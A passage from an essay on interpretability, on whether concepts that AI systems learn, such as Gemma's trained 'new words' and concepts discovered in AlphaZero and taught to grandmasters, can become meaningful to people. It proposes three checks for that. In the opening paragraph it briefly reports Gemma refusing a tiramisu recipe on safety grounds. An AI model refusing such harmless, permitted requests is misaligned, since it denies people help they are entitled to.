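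The position paper also describes a word for the quality of answers that Gemma rates highly. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained the word on the highest and lowest rated. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for answers meant to be "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 for those meant to be "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of the second kind, Gemma refused on safety grounds. People can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, but they learn it by reading the answers, which the word only helps to produce.

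### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess makes it possible to test this on people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. A strong chess program may also organise its knowledge differently from the way people do. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early layers of one grandmaster-level network encode human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers.

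Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse sequence that it had also considered. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations at step t of the better and the worse sequence, a concept is a vector v for which

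v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Among the vectors that satisfy this condition, they chose one with few nonzero entries. Positions where the same vector separates the better moves from the worse ones serve as examples of the concept.

Most vectors found this way are of little use, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did, which left under 2% of the original concepts.

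Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
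| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, results this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

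The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as looking for moves that seem unnatural. The researchers mention this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested it. The researchers did run that control on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less with random positions.

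One of the concepts shows how little of this knowledge is in words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and only then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, and so seems to have gained some understanding of the concept without having a name for it, unlike someone who knows only the name "blorp".

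### Checks for a meaningful word

Since neither a short name nor a good description guarantees that a word means something to people, one has to test people. A word has become meaningful to them if they can do the following:

- apply it correctly to texts they haven't seen, including texts that narrowly fail to qualify;
- learn it from a few examples, without the full definition;
- use it to predict something else, such as what the author believes or what the model will write next.

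"Sarcastic" should pass all three checks. Someone who recognises a film review as sarcastic can predict that the reviewer disliked the film. "Blorp" fails the first check unless people have the list with them. "Grue" passes it, since anyone with the definition and a calendar can apply the word to a new object. But nobody could learn "grue" from examples collected before 2050, because all of them would fit "green" as well. The last check requires the kind of success that entrenchment rests on, but an experiment can provide it in an afternoon.

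The experiments with new words applied the first check to Gemma, using new questions, but applied none of the three checks to people. Gemma did far worse with only ten examples in the prompt than with a trained embedding, though the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well with ten. Gemma could also combine several new words in one request, which suggests that it had learned more than a fixed response to each.

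The chess study ran the first two checks on people, with four examples per concept. But every test position was an instance of the concept, so the grandmasters never had to recognise that a concept didn't apply. They also used what they had learned only for the task they had practised, so the last check wasn't done. One could have asked them, for instance, to predict which positions AlphaZero would evaluate most differently from them.

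### Meaningful to whom?

The results of all three checks depend on who takes them. Chess players understand the question "Does this move create a fork?", but most other people don't. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of the game could learn the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues likewise expect a new word to succeed only if its concept is just beyond what its users already understand. One could therefore object that the limit on human-meaningful questions shifts whenever people learn something.

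The limit shifts, but we can still measure it for a stated audience, just as we can settle whether a feature can be phrased in a stated question language. A report might read: "After ten examples, 30 nurses sorted 200 new texts with 85% accuracy, while nurses who had studied examples with shuffled labels got 51%." Another team could repeat this with doctors or with a hundred examples. The report should also state the amount of training, since a patient person could memorise a short lookup table.

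The limit can shift only so far. If a coin toss decided a feature's value on each text, the examples would contain no information about other texts, and expertise would not help. If we choose a yes/no function at random, the chance that a given group of people will score 52% or more on 10,000 unseen texts is about one in 30,000, whoever they are and whatever examples they have studied. Different training changes which functions people can learn, but any one group can still learn only a tiny share of all functions. The share may be far larger for the features of a trained network, and we would have to test people to find out how large.
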